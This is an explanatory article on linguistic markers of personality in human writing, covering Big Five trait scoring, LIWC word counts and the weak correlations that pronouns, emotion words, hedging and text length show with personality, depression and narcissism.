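# Linguistic markers of personality in human language and in text written by language models

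## What is a linguistic marker of personality, and how is it counted?

A linguistic marker of personality is a countable feature of text whose rate is associated with a personality trait. If people who worry a lot write "I" slightly more often than others, then the rate of "I" is a marker of that tendency. The idea is older than computers, but it became practical in the 1990s, when psychologists could use cheap desktop computers and the internet to collect large amounts of text and count the words quickly. Researchers now count the same features in text from language models, often after giving the model a persona instruction, which is a prompt to write as someone with stated traits.

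Any finding about a linguistic marker of personality relates two measurements, a trait score and a word rate. Each has its own errors, and the relationship between them is usually weak enough that the errors matter.

### The trait score

Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness (interest in ideas, art and new experience), conscientiousness (order, diligence, reliability), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (compassion, politeness, trust) and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable). People differ by degree on each trait, so "an extravert" is shorthand for someone who scores well above average on extraversion. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) divides these broad traits into 15 narrower facets. Use of a word may correlate with one facet of a trait but weakly or not at all with the others.

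Personality scores come from questionnaires such as the BFI-2, which has 60 short phrases, twelve for each trait. The respondent rates each phrase from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreeing with "Tends to feel depressed, blue" raises the neuroticism score, whereas agreeing with "Is relaxed, handles stress well" lowers it. The scorer therefore subtracts the second rating from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The person's neuroticism score is the average of the twelve resulting numbers. Half the phrases for each trait are scored in reverse because some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and this balance cancels out the effect of that habit.

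Questionnaires use different names for the same trait. Soto and John call neuroticism "negative emotionality", because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis, and other researchers report emotional stability, which is the same scale reversed. A word that becomes more common as neuroticism rises therefore correlates negatively with emotional stability.

The questionnaire can be a self-report, which writers fill in about themselves, or an observer report, which a friend, a spouse or a stranger fills in about them. The two overlap but are not interchangeable. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples covering 44,178 people to find out when observers are accurate. Extraversion is easy to judge because it shows in behaviour. Neuroticism lies mostly in feelings that others cannot see, and observers judge it much better once they are close to the person.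 People may hide their disagreeable side because they know that others value agreeableness, and closeness helps observers judge this trait only a little.

Self-reports should not be the standard for judging observers' ratings. Connelly and Ones found that observers' ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did. In language research, though, some observers know the writer only through the text under study, so their ratings can follow the words closely whether or not the words reveal anything about the writer.

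### The word count

The standard tool on the language side is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, a program that James Pennebaker and colleagues first built in the early 1990s to study how people write about upsetting events. Its procedure is simple:

1. The program takes the text one word at a time, ignoring capital letters.
2. It checks whether the word is in a fixed dictionary, in which each entry belongs to one or more categories.
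3. If there is a match, it adds one to the tally of every category to which the entry belongs.
4. At the end it divides each tally by the total number of words and reports a percentage.

One word can count toward several categories. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of "cried", which the 2015 version counts as a sadness word, a negative emotion word, an emotion word of any kind, a verb and a word about the past. Some entries are stems, so "hungr*" matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". Words per sentence is an average rather than a percentage. The 2001 version ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so it can wrongly count the full stop in an unedited "Dr." as the end of a sentence.

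Human judges decide which words go into the dictionary. For LIWC2015, groups of four to eight people rated how well each candidate word fitted its category, and a word stayed if a majority agreed. The developers also checked how often people use the words and whether the words in a category tend to occur together. They did not use personality scores. The "negative emotion" category is therefore a list of words that judges associated with bad feeling, and whether its rate correlates with neuroticism has to be tested separately.

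The LIWC dictionary has grown considerably. *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (Pennebaker, Francis and Booth, 2001) describes a dictionary of 2,300 words and stems, including 345 for negative emotion and 79 for tentativeness. LIWC2007 had almost 4,500 entries, and LIWC2015 had almost 6,400, including 744 for negative emotion and 178 for tentativeness. The current version, LIWC-22, adds separate measures of positive and negative tone. Different versions can therefore give the same essay different scores, so a study's results are specific to the version it used.

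Linguists separate function words from content words, and LIWC counts both. Content words are the nouns, adjectives and ordinary verbs that carry the subject matter, such as "neighbour", "lovely" and "hate". Function words are the pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs that hold a sentence together. Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* that English has fewer than 400 function words, yet they make up over half of everyday speech. They argue that these words are worth studying because speakers choose them with almost no attention and barely remember them afterwards, so the words may show habits that people do not deliberately control.

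That is plausible, but function words also vary a lot with the occasion. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive of about 96,000 texts, "I" made up 5.75% of the words when people wrote about emotional events for an experiment and 1.04% in published writing such as novels and newspapers. This fivefold difference is much larger than any difference that personality makes, so comparing two people's "I" rates is of little use unless they were doing roughly the same thing.

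### A passage scored by hand

Here is an invented passage of 40 words:

> I hate moving house. My sister says the new flat is lovely, and maybe she is right. I am not sad to leave, but I worry over the neighbours. Perhaps they will like me. I guess we will find out.

| Measure | What counts | Tally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" rate | I (four times), my, me | 6 of 40 | 15.0% |
| Negative emotion words | hate, sad, worry | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
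| Tentative words | maybe, perhaps, guess | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Words per sentence | 40 words, 5 sentences | | 8.0 |

Of the three negative emotion words, "hate" belongs to the anger subcategory, "sad" to sadness and "worry" to anxiety. "We" does not count towards the "I" rate because first-person plural pronouns have their own category. If the writer had typed "I'm" instead of "I am", it would still count as an "I" word, but the passage would have 39 words and the "I" rate would rise to 15.4%.

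### What the count misses

The most obvious error in the table is "sad", which the program counts even though the writer says she is *not* sad. A less obvious error is "lovely", which would raise the writer's positive emotion score although the opinion is her sister's. The program would also give "lovely" the same score if someone said it ironically about a burst pipe.

Words with several meanings can be miscounted. "Mad" is an anger word in LIWC, so "mad about my lover" counts as anger. The developers have written rules by hand for a few ambiguous words, but most have none. LIWC2001, for example, counts "kind" as tentative when "of" follows it, as in "he is kind of smart", and as an emotion word otherwise.

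In *Choosing the Right Words*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) tested how often LIWC2007 emotion words convey the emotion they are counted for. Three judges read 1,000 Facebook posts that each contained such a word and decided whether it contributed to the emotion in its sentence. It did for 73% of the negative words and 68% of the positive ones, though the judges were lenient and accepted "Happy New Year" as positive emotion. The researchers then sorted 100 of the failures by cause. The largest group, 38, involved the wrong sense of the word, and another 16 involved negation. A few came from stems that matched too much, such as "numb*", which matches "number". They also cite an earlier test on a breast cancer support forum, where only 31% of the matched words conveyed the emotion.

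LIWC's *How It Works* says that these errors tend to average out. Someone who is really happy will use several positive words and few angry ones, so a stray "mad" does little harm. This is a fair defence for long texts if the errors have nothing to do with personality. Such errors add noise and make a real link look weaker than it is. But some errors may be correlated with a trait. If outgoing people swear more in fun, counting swear words as a sign of anger will make them look angrier than they are, however long the text. Swear words could still be a good marker of extraversion in that case, even though they would measure anger poorly.

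Rates are also unreliable in short texts. Each word in the invented 40-word passage accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so changing "me" to "us" would lower the "I" rate from 15% to 12.5%. If a writer's long-run rate is 5% and each word is independent of the others, the rate in a 40-word sample would typically be off by about 3.4 points. The typical error would be 0.7 points in 1,000 words and 0.2 in 10,000. Real words cluster by topic, so the true errors are probably larger. The problem is worse for rarer categories. A writer who uses negative emotion words 2% of the time would produce none in about 45% of 40-word passages. The developers advise some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words.

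### How strong is a link?

Once every writer has a trait score and a word rate, researchers usually summarize the link between the two with the correlation, r. They convert each trait score and word rate to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its mean (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean), multiply each writer's two numbers together, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if people high on the trait tend to use more of the words, negative if they tend to use fewer, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation.

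The square of r is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. At r = .10, the trait accounts for 1% of the variation in the word rate, and topic, audience, mood and chance account for the rest. In the main meta-analysis, *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (2022), by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, the strongest correlations with self-reported traits were about .10.

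Other studies, including many that give a model a "high" and a "low" version of a trait, compare two groups. They report d, the gap between the group means in standard deviations. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

The derivation assumes that the word rate has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and that the group means differ by d. Membership is coded as −½ and +½, so its standard deviation is ½. The covariance of membership and word rate is then d/4, and the variance of the word rate across both groups is 1 + d²/4. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula above.

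| d | r | Shared variance | Chance that a random member of the higher group has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | .10 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | .24 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | .37 | 14% | 71% |
| 1.0 | .45 | 20% | 76% |
| 2.0 | .71 | 50% | 92% |

So r = .10 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. If "I" made up 5% of words on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the two groups would average 4.8% and 5.2%, a difference of four words per thousand. Someone who guessed a writer's group from their "I" rate would be right only slightly more than half the time.

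Converting a correlation into a difference between groups needs care when the trait is continuous, because the difference depends on where the researcher divides the scale. With r = .10 and normally distributed scores, the upper and lower halves of a population differ by about 0.16 standard deviations in word rate, and the top and bottom quarters by about 0.25. Comparing only extreme scorers therefore gives a larger d for the same underlying correlation.

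For comparison, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found that self-reports and informant reports correlated between .63 and .72 for four of the Big Five, and .42 for openness. In an early test of LIWC, 72 students wrote either about their deepest feelings on starting college or, unemotionally, about an object or event, and judges rated the essays. LIWC's negative emotion count correlated .75 with the judges' ratings across all the essays but only .38 among essays on the same assignment, so much of the agreement came from the difference between the two tasks.

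Unreliable questionnaires also lower correlations. Some papers therefore report ρ, which is r divided by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability (roughly, how consistently its items measure the same thing). The supplement to the meta-analysis gives average reliabilities of .77 to .87 for the 44-item version of the Big Five Inventory, but only about .40 for openness and agreeableness on a ten-item questionnaire. An observed r of .10 becomes a ρ of .11 if the reliability is .80, and .16 if it is .40.

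Weak correlations also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .10 at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 780 people. With 100 people, a correlation must reach about .20 to be significant, so the markers that small studies report as significant tend to look stronger than they are.

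## Do pronouns and emotion words reveal personality in human writing?

Pronouns and emotion words reveal personality only slightly. People who score high on neuroticism write "I" and negative emotion words a little more often than other people do. Researchers have found this in student essays, blogs and Facebook posts, but the correlations are only around .10, too weak to infer much about any one writer. Negative emotion words also correlate about as strongly with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness as with neuroticism.

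### From student essays to Facebook

The modern research begins with a 1999 study by James Pennebaker and Laura King. They first checked whether people use certain kinds of words at a fairly stable rate, since only a stable habit can reflect personality. They used texts that the same people had written on different occasions: diaries by 15 patients in an addiction treatment centre, class assignments by 35 students, and journal abstracts by 40 social psychologists. More than 36 features of language were reasonably consistent across each person's texts.

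Pennebaker and King compared writing by more than 1,200 students with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Students high in neuroticism used "I" and negative emotion words more often, and students high in extraversion used more positive emotion words. Pennebaker and King called the effects modest. The students also wrote short texts for an assigned task, so it was unclear whether the same links would appear in writing that people do for their own reasons.

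In 2010, Yarkoni studied this in 694 blogs, after inviting nearly 5,000 bloggers by email. The blogs averaged about 115,000 words each and covered about two years. He tested 330 correlations between 66 word categories and five personality traits. Of these, 145 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 17 expected by chance. Neuroticism correlated .12 with the rate of "I" and .16 with negative emotion words. The strongest correlation in the emotion categories was between agreeableness and anger words, at −.23.

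Only 15 of the 30 correlations that Pennebaker and King reported were significant again in the blogs. Some real correlations could have been missed because only 576 of the bloggers had Big Five scores. A sample of that size would detect a true correlation of .10 about two times in three, so if all 30 correlations were real and of that size, about 20 should have replicated. Some of the original 30 were therefore probably flukes, or weaker than they first looked. Three quarters of the bloggers were women, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since more than 90% of the significant correlations stayed significant when Yarkoni controlled for sex and age.

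*Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), by the group that checked LIWC's emotion words by hand, was the largest study of personality and language up to that time. It covered Facebook updates by 74,859 volunteers who had taken a personality questionnaire through an app. Each had posted at least 1,000 words, with an average of 4,129 words over 206 updates. The researchers controlled for sex and age, because women use "I" more than men and people use it less as they get older. Most of their LIWC results agreed in direction with earlier ones, except for openness, where about half had the opposite sign to Yarkoni's.

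LIWC can find links only for words already in its categories. Schwartz and colleagues therefore also correlated every reasonably common word and phrase with each trait, which they call open-vocabulary analysis. Neurotic users wrote "hate", "depressed" and "sick of" more often. Less predictably, users low in neuroticism wrote "vacation", "beach", "church" and "team" more often, and introverts wrote more about computers and Japanese cartoons. Words like these probably reflect how people spend their time more than their writing style.

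### The pooled correlations

In *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, Koutsoumpis and colleagues pooled these three studies with many others, for a total of 31 samples and 85,724 people. They averaged the correlation of each of 52 LIWC categories with each of the five traits. The self-report results come from 25 of the samples and about 84,000 people. The amount of text per person varied from about 43 words in one sample to 766 in Pennebaker and King's and 115,423 in Yarkoni's. When two coders extracted numbers from the same papers, they disagreed on 19% of the entries at first, partly because some papers report neuroticism and others report its reverse. The coders then met and settled the disagreements.

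The Facebook study supplied about 72,000 to 73,000 people for each trait, or 87% of the self-report total. The other 24 samples together supplied 11,275. The Facebook volunteers were mostly young, with a mean age of 23, and posted between 2009 and 2011.

The Facebook sample dominates the averages more for some word categories than for others. The usual methods of meta-analysis weight samples roughly in proportion to their size when results are similar, but give small samples more than their proportional share when results differ across samples. The published 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty around each average, suggest that both happened here. For "I" and neuroticism, the interval runs from .06 to .13 after correction for unreliable questionnaires. This is about five times as wide as it would be if one simply pooled 83,000 people, so the smaller samples evidently had considerable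 influence. For "we" and neuroticism, the interval is only −.06 to −.05, as expected if nearly all the weight came from Facebook.

The table gives average correlations with self-reported traits, not corrected for unreliability. The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* lists emotional stability, so the signs in the last column are reversed.

| Word category | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
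|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −.06 | −.02 | .01 | −.01 | .09 |
| "We" | .00 | .04 | .06 | .06 | −.05 |
| All pronouns | −.07 | .00 | .03 | .02 | .07 |
| Negative emotion | .01 | −.10 | −.03 | −.08 | .11 |
| Anger | .04 | −.09 | −.02 | −.11 | .06 |
| Anxiety | −.01 | −.03 | −.02 | −.02 | .09 |
| Sadness | .01 | −.03 | .00 | −.02 | .06 |
| Swearing | .02 | −.10 | .02 | −.09 | .04 |
| Positive emotion | −.02 | .05 | .06 | .09 | −.02 |

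The rate of "I" correlates .09 with neuroticism and close to zero with conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Outgoing people apparently don't write about themselves more than others do, though one might expect them to. "I" also has a weak negative correlation with openness. In Yarkoni's blogs this was −.16, compared with .12 for neuroticism, so frequent use of "I" was at least as good a sign of low interest in art and ideas as of anxiety. This is possibly because open people more often write about something other than their own day.

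People who use "we" more often tend to be more extraverted and agreeable and slightly less neurotic, which fits the idea that sociable people have more shared activities to report. Because use of "I" rises with neuroticism while use of "we" falls slightly, the total pronoun rate is a poorer marker of neuroticism than "I" alone.

### Negative emotion words do not single out neuroticism

Negative emotion words have the strongest correlation with neuroticism in the table, but their negative correlations with conscientiousness and agreeableness are nearly as large. If a writer uses these words one standard deviation more than average, the best estimate based on that alone is that the writer is 0.11 standard deviations above average in neuroticism, 0.10 below average in conscientiousness and 0.08 below average in agreeableness. Frequent use of these words is therefore only slightly better evidence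 that a writer is anxious than that the writer is disorganized or quarrelsome. In the blogs Yarkoni studied, the correlation was stronger for conscientiousness (−.18) than for neuroticism (.16).

The negative emotion category is related to neuroticism, low agreeableness and low conscientiousness because it combines anxiety words and anger words. Anxiety words correlate .09 with neuroticism and no more than .03 in either direction with any other trait. Anger words correlate mainly with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness, and only .06 with neuroticism. A researcher studying neuroticism would do better to count anxiety words, if there is enough text, because these words are rare. In Yarkoni's study, anxiety was one of only two categories whose rates in two random halves of the same blog correlated below .6.

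Overlap between the traits is another possible explanation, but only for part of the pattern. Neurotic people tend to describe themselves as less conscientious and less agreeable. If neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −.40, a category that correlated at .11 with neuroticism, and was related to conscientiousness only through neuroticism, would correlate with conscientiousness at about −.04 (.11 × −.40). The observed correlation is −.10.

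The large number of participants makes the anger results look more certain than they are. The corrected correlation between anger words and conscientiousness averaged −.16 in samples that used LIWC2007, but −.04 in those that used LIWC2015, with an interval that includes zero. The link was also about three times as strong in informal language as in more formal language. Schwartz and colleagues applied LIWC2007 to Facebook posts, which are informal, so it is hard to separate the effects of the dictionary, the style of writing and the peculiarities of one very large sample. Newer studies also tend to find a weaker link between negative emotion words and neuroticism, by about .06 per decade of publication. The correlation of .11 is therefore an average across different dictionaries and texts, and a new study could reasonably find a smaller one.

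Anxious people seem to use more negative emotion words, like "worry" and "hate", but about as many positive ones, like "love" and "nice". Use of positive emotion words correlates only −.02 with neuroticism, compared with .09 with agreeableness, .06 with extraversion and .05 with conscientiousness.

### "I" and narcissism

The common belief that frequent use of "I" is a sign of vanity once had some evidence behind it. In *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*, Raskin and Shaw (1988) asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any topic. Those who scored higher on a narcissism questionnaire used "I" more. But with 48 people, a correlation must reach about .28 to be statistically significant, and almost no correlation in this field is that strong.

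Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, repeated the test with 4,811 people across five laboratories, in English and German, using five measures of narcissism. The tasks included describing oneself, producing a stream of consciousness and talking about something impersonal. The overall correlation between narcissism and first-person singular pronouns was .01 (the abstract gave .02 before a correction). It was also close to zero for each type of task, and for "I", "me" and "my" separately. This is strong evidence against the popular reading, because the study had about a hundred times as many people as the original and covered the situations in which self-importance would be most likely to show.

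Psychologists distinguish grandiose narcissism, which involves feeling superior and entitled, from vulnerable narcissism, in which self-absorption goes with insecurity and a fear of criticism. In *Notes from the Underground*, Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues ran five studies with between 211 and 1,253 people each and found that vulnerable narcissism does go with more frequent use of "I". In the second study, they traced this to the overlap between vulnerable narcissism and neuroticism, and they replicated the result in the third, using a plan they had registered in advance.

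Holtzman and colleagues also combined the available results and found that use of "I" correlated at .15 with neuroticism, .14 with rumination (repeatedly going over one's troubles), .12 with vulnerable narcissism and .10 with depression. Rumination statistically accounted for part of the link with neuroticism. This is plausible because it is hard to dwell on one's own problems without saying "I", but these correlations cannot show that rumination causes people to use the word more. Their correlation for neuroticism is higher than the .09 in the larger meta-analysis. The two meta-analyses cover different sets of texts, and a set with more personal writing would probably give a higher correlation.

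### Depression or general distress?

Clinicians have been more interested in whether using "I" indicates depression. In *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, Edwards and Holtzman (2017) combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an average of .13, with an interval from .10 to .16. Journals are more likely to print positive findings, which can make an effect look larger than it is, but the meta-analysis included many unpublished correlations, and these did not differ detectably from the published ones. The correlation was similar in men and women.

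Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, found a slightly lower value, .10, in pooled data from 4,754 people in the United States and Germany. The two figures are compatible, since their intervals overlap, but they are not fully independent. Edwards and Holtzman also co-authored the later study, and some of the same participants may appear in both studies.

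The later study also examines negative emotionality, or neuroticism. Depressed people tend to score high on it, so depression and "I" might be linked only because both go with general distress. The link between depression and "I" shrank substantially when Tackman and colleagues controlled for negative emotionality, but the link between negative emotionality and "I" did not shrink in this way when they controlled for depression. They conclude that "I" is better seen as a marker of general proneness to distress than of depression in particular.

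A worked example shows how such a result can arise. Take the correlations of .10 and .15 that Holtzman and colleagues give for depression and neuroticism, and assume that depression and neuroticism correlate .60 with each other. The partial correlation between depression and "I", which is the correlation that remains among people with equal neuroticism, is

(.10 − .15 × .60) / √((1 − .15²)(1 − .60²)) = .01

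Swapping the two traits gives

(.15 − .10 × .60) / √((1 − .10²)(1 − .60²)) = .11

In this example, almost nothing remains of the depression link, while most of the neuroticism link remains. A difference of only .05 between the two original correlations is enough to produce this contrast. That calls for some caution, because if one questionnaire just measures the same distress more reliably, more of its link will tend to remain. Either way, screening people for depression with the "I" rate would also pick up people who were anxious or irritable.

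The link also depends on what people are writing or talking about. Tackman and colleagues found it when people wrote or spoke about personal matters, but not in impersonal tasks. Blue (2018), in *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*, gives a recent breakup as an example of a personal subject and describing a picture as an impersonal one. The link may also vary among personal subjects. Nalabandian and Ireland (2019), in *Depressed Individuals Use Negative Self-Focused Language When Recalling Recent Interactions*, found the pattern when depressed people recalled time with a romantic partner, but not when they recalled time with family or friends. The larger studies did not divide subjects this finely, and the result needs replication.

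In the pooled data, "I" and "me" correlated with depression and negative emotionality, but "my" did not. Tackman and Matthias Mehl suggest that "my" shifts attention from the self to another person or thing, as in "my sister". LIWC's "I" category includes all three forms, so it mixes two useful words with one that seems to add only noise.

Popular accounts can make the effect sound larger than it is. Mehl told Blue that an average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, of which about 1,400 are "I", "me" or "my", and that people prone to distress may say up to 2,000 of them. If the "I" rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as in the earlier example, one standard deviation is 320 words a day. At a correlation of .10, someone two standard deviations above average in negative emotionality would be expected to have an "I" rate only 0.2 standard deviations above average, which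 is 64 extra words a day, for a total of about 1,460. The figure of 2,000 is therefore better understood as a level some heavy users reach than as the usual effect of being prone to distress.

### Why the links are so weak

Part of the reason is that questionnaire answers describe what a person is generally like, based on years of experience, while a text records what that person wrote on one occasion, perhaps in a good mood or about a dull subject. A single text is therefore an unreliable measure of how often someone usually uses pronouns or emotion words.

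Unreliability on either side lowers the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and a word rate from one short text has a reliability of .40, a true correlation of .15 will appear as

.15 × √(.80 × .40) = .08

The corrected correlations in *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* account for unreliable questionnaires but not for unreliable word counts, so they probably still understate how strongly personality is linked to people's long-run word use. Consistent with this, Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that longer texts mostly gave stronger correlations.

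But more text does not make the correlations much stronger. Yarkoni had an average of over 100,000 words per blogger, and word-use rates in two random halves of each blog correlated .81 on average. Even if a whole blog were no more reliable than half of one, correcting for this would raise the correlation between negative emotion words and neuroticism only from .16 to .18. Two years of posts are enough to measure how often someone uses negative emotion words in a blog, but that rate is still a poor guide to neuroticism, so most of the weakness must come from somewhere else.

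Much of the variation in people's use of emotion words probably comes from topic. A calm person writing about a funeral will use more sad words than an anxious person writing about a holiday. Assigning everyone the same topic makes comparisons fairer, but the researcher loses whatever people's choice of topic would reveal. When people choose their own topics, as bloggers do, the choice may reflect personality, but it also reflects their job, their family and the week they have had. The dictionary's miscounts also add some noise.

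Combining many weak markers helps, but only to a limited extent. All the LIWC categories together explain an average of 5.1% of the variation in a trait after correction for unreliable questionnaires, and 3.8% without the correction. The corrected figure is highest for openness (6.7%) and agreeableness (6.5%) and lowest for neuroticism (3.7%) and extraversion (3.4%). So neuroticism, the trait with the best-known word markers, is one of the hardest to estimate from LIWC. The "I" rate and negative emotion words would account for about 2% of its variation if they did not overlap, and the remaining categories add little.

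The 37 categories of content words explain 4.0% of trait variation on average, and the 9 categories of function words explain 1.4%. Chung and Pennebaker argue that function words are especially revealing. Function words do explain slightly more per category, but most of the information about personality is in what people write about.

LIWC misses some of the information in the text. Schwartz and colleagues trained statistical models on three quarters of their Facebook users and tested them on the rest. Predictions from LIWC categories correlated between .21 and .29 with questionnaire scores, with neuroticism the lowest of the five traits. Predictions from individual words, phrases and automatically generated topics correlated between .31 and .42, and adding the LIWC categories did not improve them. Neuroticism was again the lowest, tied with agreeableness at .31. This means that even with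 thousands of words from each person, the best model explained only about 10% of the variation in how neurotic people said they were.

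## What do hedging, sentence length and word length say about a person?

Hedging, sentence length and word length are weak clues to personality, as are pronouns and emotion words. Introverts hedge slightly more than extraverts, and people high in openness use slightly more long words and articles ("a", "an" and "the"). Sentence length has no well-established link with any of the five traits, partly because few researchers have measured it.

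The table's average correlations with self-reported traits come from the supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*. They are again uncorrected, with the signs reversed for neuroticism. The meta-analysis did not cover words per sentence.

| Measure | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words (maybe, perhaps) | .01 | −.05 | −.07 | −.03 | .03 |
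| Certainty words (always, never) | .02 | .01 | .02 | .04 | .01 |
| Discrepancy words (should, would) | −.03 | −.03 | −.03 | .00 | .06 |
| Negations (no, not) | −.03 | −.06 | −.04 | −.05 | .07 |
| Articles | .08 | .02 | −.04 | −.02 | −.05 |
| Words over six letters | .09 | .02 | −.02 | .00 | −.04 |
| Total word count | .06 | .01 | .03 | .00 | .05 |

### Hedging goes with introversion more than anxiety

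Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" correlate −.07 with extraversion and only .03 with neuroticism. In the meta-analysis, only words about social life correlate as strongly with extraversion. But a correlation of −.07 is small, and the most and least extraverted quarters of a population would differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations in how often they hedge. People who hedge a lot also tend to be slightly less conscientious.

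Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007), in *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*, found much the same in 2,479 essays by psychology students, who had 20 minutes to write whatever came to mind. Tentative words correlated −.06 with extraversion, −.06 with conscientiousness and .01 with neuroticism. The collection extends the one Pennebaker and King studied in 1999, so it partly overlaps with the meta-analysis. Pennebaker and King also reported that open people use more tentative words, but that correlation was only .05 in the larger set of essays and is close to zero in the pooled data.

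Neuroticism is more strongly linked to negations and discrepancy words than to tentative words. Discrepancy words compare how things are with how they might or ought to be. Anxiety therefore seems to show more in sentences like "I should have called" and "I can't sleep" than in "perhaps I'll call". The link with tentative words is stronger in longer texts, so short samples may understate it. But the blogs Yarkoni studied are so much longer than most other samples that this trend may depend heavily on them.

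It is unclear why introverts hedge more. Mairesse and colleagues cite the idea that introverts take longer to reflect on what they say, which could lead them to qualify it more. Topic could also explain the link, since extraverts write more about other people, and describing last night's party requires less hedging than discussing what to do after graduation. Although extraverts hedge less, they don't seem to express much more certainty, as their use of words like "always" and "never" correlates only .02 with extraversion.

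A small study could easily miss links this weak. For *Personality and Language*, Gill (2004) collected e-mails from 105 students and recent graduates, who each wrote two messages to a good friend. Tentative words were not among the categories that correlated with extraversion or neuroticism, even at a lenient 10% significance level. But with 105 people, a correlation has to reach about .16 to be significant at that level, which is more than twice the pooled figure for extraversion.

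### What the tentative category counts

LIWC identifies hedging by vocabulary. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* (Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, 2007) describes a "tentative" category of 155 words and stems. Linguists instead define hedging by what an expression does in its sentence. George Lakoff, who popularized the term in the 1970s, applied it to any expression that makes a statement more or less fuzzy, from "sort of" to "strictly speaking".

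The same word can do quite different jobs:

- "Perhaps the train is late" expresses doubt.
- "Perhaps you could close the window" is a polite request from someone who has no doubt about wanting it closed.
- "The difference perhaps reflects the small sample" is scholarly caution, which a confident researcher may use as readily as a timid one.

LIWC counts a tentative word the same way whether it expresses doubt, politeness or caution. It also counts "guess" in "Guess who I saw!", which is not a hedge. If doubt is associated with anxiety but politeness and caution are not, counting them together would weaken the correlation with neuroticism. The correlation of .03 is therefore better evidence about LIWC's list of tentative words than about self-doubt.

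The category also misses many hedges. "I think" is among the most common hedges in English, but LIWC2007 classifies "think" as an insight word. It classifies "could" and "would" as discrepancy words, although "that could be true" is a typical hedge. The discrepancy category, which has the stronger link to neuroticism, therefore mixes some hedges with regrets and obligations like "I should have called".

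Linguists also distinguish hedges that blur the content of a statement ("about forty people came") from those that weaken the speaker's commitment to it ("I think forty people came"). The two kinds may be linked to different traits. Oberlander and Gill (2004) report in *Individual differences and implicit language* that extraverts in the e-mail study were vaguer about quantities, although extraverts generally use fewer tentative words.

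The 155 words in LIWC's tentative category don't tend to occur together, either. LIWC's developers measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if texts that contain a lot of one word in a category also contain a lot of the others, and near 0 if they don't. Based on how often each word occurs, alpha was .13 for tentative words and .61 for negative emotion words, though this method tends to underestimate consistency. Alpha for tentative words was .87 when the developers recorded only whether each word appeared, but Pennebaker and colleagues warn that this method can overestimate consistency because longer texts contain more of every word. A person's total rate of hedging could still be stable if one writer always prefers "maybe" and another "I guess", but the alpha of .13 is a reason not to treat the words as a measure of a single habit.

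To check how each word functions, people would have to read the texts, which is slow, and they might disagree. *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective for the analysis of large online datasets* (Hunter and Grant, 2025) describes this as a possible tension between reliability and validity. A program always gives the same text the same score, but the score may not measure what the researcher wants to know.

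### Total word count and sentence length

Total word count, words per sentence and word length are different measures, since a long text can have short sentences and a long sentence can have short words. They are easy to confuse because all three go up when someone writes more elaborately.

Total word count measures different things in different tasks. In a 20-minute essay it mostly measures how fast someone writes, and in a blog it measures how much someone has posted over the years. If everyone has to write 500 words, it measures almost nothing. In the essays that Mairesse and colleagues studied, word count correlated .06 with neuroticism, .05 with openness and .03 with extraversion, close to the pooled figures. Gill found a correlation of .18 with extraversion in the e-mails he studied, but with 105 writers the true value could be anywhere from about zero to .36.

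Researchers also need to account for word count because it can create other apparent markers. One common measure of vocabulary is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat words like "the" and "and". In the LIWC2007 manual, its correlation with word count is about −.80. In the student essays, this measure correlated −.10 with neuroticism. Neuroticism also correlated .06 with word count, so length alone would produce a correlation of about −.05 (.06 × −.80), about half of the observed correlation.

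In their review of earlier research, Mairesse and colleagues list long sentences as a sign of introversion. In the essays they analyzed, however, words per sentence correlated −.01 with extraversion. With 2,479 writers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.05 to .03, so any link in this kind of writing is probably very weak. The correlations with conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were between −.02 and .02. Only openness had a significant correlation, of .06.

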